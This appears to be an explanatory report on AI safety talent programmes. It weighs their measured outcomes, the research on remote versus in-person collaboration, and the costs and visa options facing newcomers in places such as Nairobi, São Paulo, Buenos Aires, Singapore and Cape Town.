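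| AI Safety Camp | – | 130 in one edition | $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher | 43 jobs and 10 new organisations, from all editions |
| Apart's hackathons | – | Over 5,000 at 45 events | About $42 a place | 22 papers and 30 jobs, including its longer programmes |
| Cape Town fellowship | Over 1,000 | 10 | About $20,500 a fellow | Too recent for job figures |

### Why job figures don't show what a programme caused

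The figures in the last column, like the fellowships' job figures, include people who would have found work in the field anyway. If all 342 people took BlueDot's 2022 course, about 109 more of them were working on AI safety afterwards than before, at a cost to BlueDot of about £1,400 for each additional person. If 80 of those 109 would have made the change without the course, it produced only 29 career changes, at about £5,200 each. The 80 is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, has said that people take it because the topic already interests them.

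*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examines how 17 of the field's training programmes measure their results. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or other non-participants. Only two said how many people had answered the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp, one of the least well funded programmes, had gone further than the others by paying for an outside assessment and publishing all of it, including its least flattering estimate. The assessment was not completely independent, since Holton and Yagudin disclose in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the directors of the firm that did it had attended the camp.

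Thomas-Walters also points out that a new hire adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. A programme in São Paulo might easily meet the first condition but not the second, if the graduate it sends to Berkeley takes a job that 50 other people could have done.

Programmes could run the first test fairly easily because they already score their applicants. They could then make the comparison suggested earlier, between people who narrowly won a place and people who narrowly missed one. Thomas-Walters suggests looking up both groups eighteen months later, mostly from public profiles, after getting permission or establishing another legal basis for using the data. Most programmes are too small to do this alone. If 40% of those accepted and 30% of those narrowly rejected were working in the field, the margin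 of error on that ten-point difference would be about 17 points with 60 people in each group, and about seven with 400. SPAR is one of the few programmes that might be large enough to get a useful answer by itself, by comparing the person each mentor chose with the runner-up.

One ML4Good organiser objected that this comparison would miss the participants who matter most. The organiser expected the best three people in a camp of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and said those three are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to another reader who made a similar point, argued that the strongest people are also the most likely to find a job without any programme. Both could be right, in which case the comparison would show whether a camp should take 20 people rather than 15, but not whether the camp should exist.

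Ryan Kidd of MATS replied differently, saying that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner. A programme that saves someone a year is useful even if they would have entered the field eventually. Thomas-Walters thought this made the comparison easier, since the time to find a first job is simple to measure.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment. The assessment has no comparison group, but the organisation said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. But none of these designs would show whether living in a hub helps. To test that, a programme with places both in Berkeley and online would have to find people willing to accept either and assign them at random.

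### What distance does to people who work together

Research from other fields gives some idea of what such a lottery might show. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) studied 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. It called a paper disruptive if later researchers tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on. About 28% of papers by teams in one place were disruptive, compared with about 22% when team members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Remote colleagues more often shared technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less often came up with the research together.

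These teams were not assigned at random, so the type of project may explain why some of them worked at a distance. A scientist who needs one particular measurement may look for a specialist abroad, while a scientist with a vague but exciting idea may talk to whoever is next door. If so, bringing a remote team together would not make its paper more original. Citations are also only a rough measure of a paper's importance.

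The way remote teams divided their work is more relevant to newcomers, who need to finish a first project more than they need to make a breakthrough. A remote fellow could spend three months running a mentor's experiments without learning why the mentor chose that question and dropped two others. A reading list can't explain this, but the mentor can do so remotely by spending the first two meetings on the choice of question before assigning any tasks.

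*The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) is closer to an experiment. The team analysed the emails, calls, messages and meetings of 61,182 American employees of Microsoft during the first half of 2020, when the company sent nearly everyone home. Some already worked from home, but their habits changed too, because their children were out of school and their colleagues had left the office. The team subtracted the changes in this group from the changes in everyone else to try to isolate the effect of working remotely. Remote work cut the share of time that people spent with colleagues in other parts of the company by about a quarter. People also spent less time with weaker contacts and added fewer new contacts.

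The subtraction works only if the pandemic affected both groups equally in other ways, which is hard to check. The researchers also measured communication, not the quality of work. Still, the result suggests that distance hinders making acquaintances more than keeping them. For somebody in Nairobi, the first meeting may be worth travelling for, while video calls may be enough to maintain the relationship over the next six months.

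Virtual conferences make a first meeting much cheaper to arrange. *Conference demographics and footprint changed by virtual platforms* (Skiles et al., 2022) compared scientific conferences before and after they moved online in 2020. The number of women attending rose by as much as 253%. Attending one in person had cost a researcher from Africa between 80% and 250% of their country's annual income per person, compared with about 3% for an American.

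More men came as well, so a large rise in the number of women need not mean a large rise in their share. Registration counts also don't show who talked to whom. Someone in Manila might register for a Californian conference but miss most of it because of the time difference. Robert Harling found during the pandemic that a virtual conference can work well for arranged meetings, but it is probably much worse for people who rely on meeting others by chance.

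### The weekend or the city?

In December 2025 an organiser of rationalist events who lives in Boston argued on LessWrong that people often credit Berkeley with something a good weekend event can do anywhere. The organiser described a visitor, based on several real people, who goes to a conference at Lighthaven and stays up late every night talking to strangers who soon feel like old friends. He moves to Berkeley for more of this, but finds that half of his new friends live in places like Austin, Seattle and New York. The others have jobs, some live as far away as San Jose, and his lunches are no longer catered. In the organiser's view, the visitor had enjoyed being in one building with dozens of interesting people and nothing else to do, which came from the conference rather than from Berkeley.

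The organiser had the same experience at a gathering in New York, noticed that the people they liked best came from Boston, and moved there instead. They suggest asking new friends where they live before deciding where to go. They also admit that Berkeley has the most rationalists and the best events of this kind. The organiser leads the New York gathering and was selling tickets for it in the same post, so they had a reason to favour this advice.

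The experiments on conference meetings partly support the argument. At Harvard, spending 90 minutes in the same room made two scientists noticeably more likely to apply for a grant together. Small three-day workshops had a much larger effect, and the scientists didn't have to relocate in either case.

But the organiser was writing mainly about friendship, and a career also depends on people knowing how well you work. After a weekend together, a research lead may remember a newcomer as clever and pleasant but not know whether she finishes what she starts. The Lightcone office produced few new collaborations except between people with a long history, which suggests that time together matters, and people in the same city can spend more of it together easily. People who live in a hub can also take up an offer the same week, and they gradually come to see an odd career as normal, while visitors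 go home to people who may still think it is odd.

A newcomer could try to combine the benefits of regional events and remote programmes by meeting a researcher at a workshop and then working with them remotely for three months. Meeting in person makes the researcher more likely to answer her email, and the project gives them work on which to base a recommendation. A single person who already has the right to work in the United States would probably still gain more from a summer in Berkeley, but for a parent in São Paulo, the combination may be nearly as useful at a small fraction of the cost.

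### Three plans for a researcher in Nairobi

Wanjiru, a hypothetical machine-learning engineer in Nairobi, wants to work in AI safety within about a year. She could stay there and do everything remotely, add two ten-day visits to London, or try to move to London. The table uses the London rent and health surcharge given earlier, assumes that return flights cost $900 each and a visitor visa about $170, and leaves out food. The number of contacts for the two visits assumes that she attends a conference each time and makes eight or nine useful connections there, the average that EA Global attendees report. The number for moving comes from the earlier example of a month in Berkeley.

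| | Remote only | Remote with two visits | Moving to London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the first year | Close to nothing | About $2,800 | About $17,900 for the flight, rent and health surcharge, before visa fees |
| Visa | None | Visitor visa, which doesn't let her take a job | Work visa, usually with an employer as sponsor |
| Likely contacts | A mentor and perhaps five other participants | The same, plus about 17 people | Perhaps 30 in the first month, then fewer |
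| Chance of an endorsement | Good, if a programme accepts her | Good, and easier to pass on | Best, if she has work to do there |

The visa is a bigger obstacle to moving than the cost. Wanjiru needs a job or a fellowship before she can move to London, and either one will usually pay her. So for most Kenyans, moving is something that one of the other plans might lead to, rather than an alternative to them.

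The two visits would cost $2,800, which is more than Kenya's annual income per person. They probably aren't worth it at the beginning, when she would have little to discuss and would mostly hear what she could learn from a free course. They may be worth it after a SPAR project, because she would have results to show, and her mentor could suggest people to meet and write to them beforehand. If both visits fall within six months, one visitor visa will usually cover them. A travel grant could pay for the flight, though the grant or visa decision might not come in time. She could also apply for a fellowship in Cape Town or Singapore, which would pay her a stipend.

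Brazilians need a visa for the United States but only a cheap electronic permit to visit Britain, so they run much less risk of losing the money they spend on a trip there. They can also live and work in Argentina under a regional agreement. For an engineer from São Paulo who wants daily company more than famous names, moving to Buenos Aires may be easier than moving to any of the usual hubs.

### Local jobs, or a way out?

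The Buenos Aires group BAISH is the largest AI safety group in Latin America, with more than 250 people in its chat group and 50 to 80 at its monthly events, about half of them new. *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow* says that BAISH played a key part in getting five members, including some of its directors, into full-time jobs and helped 20 into training programmes elsewhere. The employers it names include Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, neither of which is Argentine. BAISH also helped with part of a delegation of 16 Argentines to EA Global in London in May 2026, where the delegates could introduce one another to other attendees.

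People can sometimes work for a foreign employer without moving abroad. Apart is mainly remote, so an Argentine can work there and still attend the monthly event. Kairos also hires remotely, although it pays senior staff up to $270,000 in the Bay Area and up to $195,000 outside the main hubs. Remote jobs may be the best outcome for a regional group, because the people who get them can stay and mentor newcomers.

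However, the region still mostly "feeds people outward", according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*. A group that loses its best people every year has to keep starting again with beginners. The region's two best-known programmes, one in Brazil and one in Mexico City, have closed. No university there has a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety, so researchers in Buenos Aires do much of their work at hackathons and as volunteers.

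Paying local organisers full-time would not take much money. BAISH puts a senior full-time salary in Buenos Aires at $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. Kairos offers generalists in the Bay Area up to $200,000, which would cover five such salaries. BAISH had 16 volunteers and could not use most of its grants for salaries. If a shortage of organisers' time limits local groups, as it did in Bogotá, a first full-time salary may help them more than another event.

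Singapore has got further. When the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened its shared office, the members who gave talks worked for organisations such as FAR.AI, Truthful AI and Apart, according to SASH, so the office came before most of the local jobs. FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026) reports that FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States there in August 2026. The shared office may have contributed, but FAR.AI also praised Singapore's technical ambition and its commitment to responsible AI. The fellowship described in SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* offers S$5,000 a month with free housing and travel, and its mentors come from Tsinghua and Fudan as well as Oxford. A newcomer there can meet Chinese researchers who might never get to a party in Berkeley. But ties to the older hubs remain, and the founder SASH lists as its managing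 director lives mainly in London.

In Cape Town, some of the money comes from IDRC, a Canadian government body, rather than the field's usual donors. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes a network of laboratories at public universities, including the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. A university can employ people for longer than a three-month fellowship and set its own priorities, which for this hub include strengthening democracy. Prague has a similar advantage on a smaller scale, because its Alignment of Complex Systems group belongs to Charles University and gives researchers a reason to stay.

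Wanjiru would find less of this in Nairobi. The ILINA Program, which supports African researchers, pays its junior fellows $5,000 for a seminar and a research project that together run from April to November, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*. The fellowship is remote, with occasional in-person meetings. ILINA's coordinator took his first law degree in Nairobi and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, near the London hub, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. He can still help people in Kenya from there.
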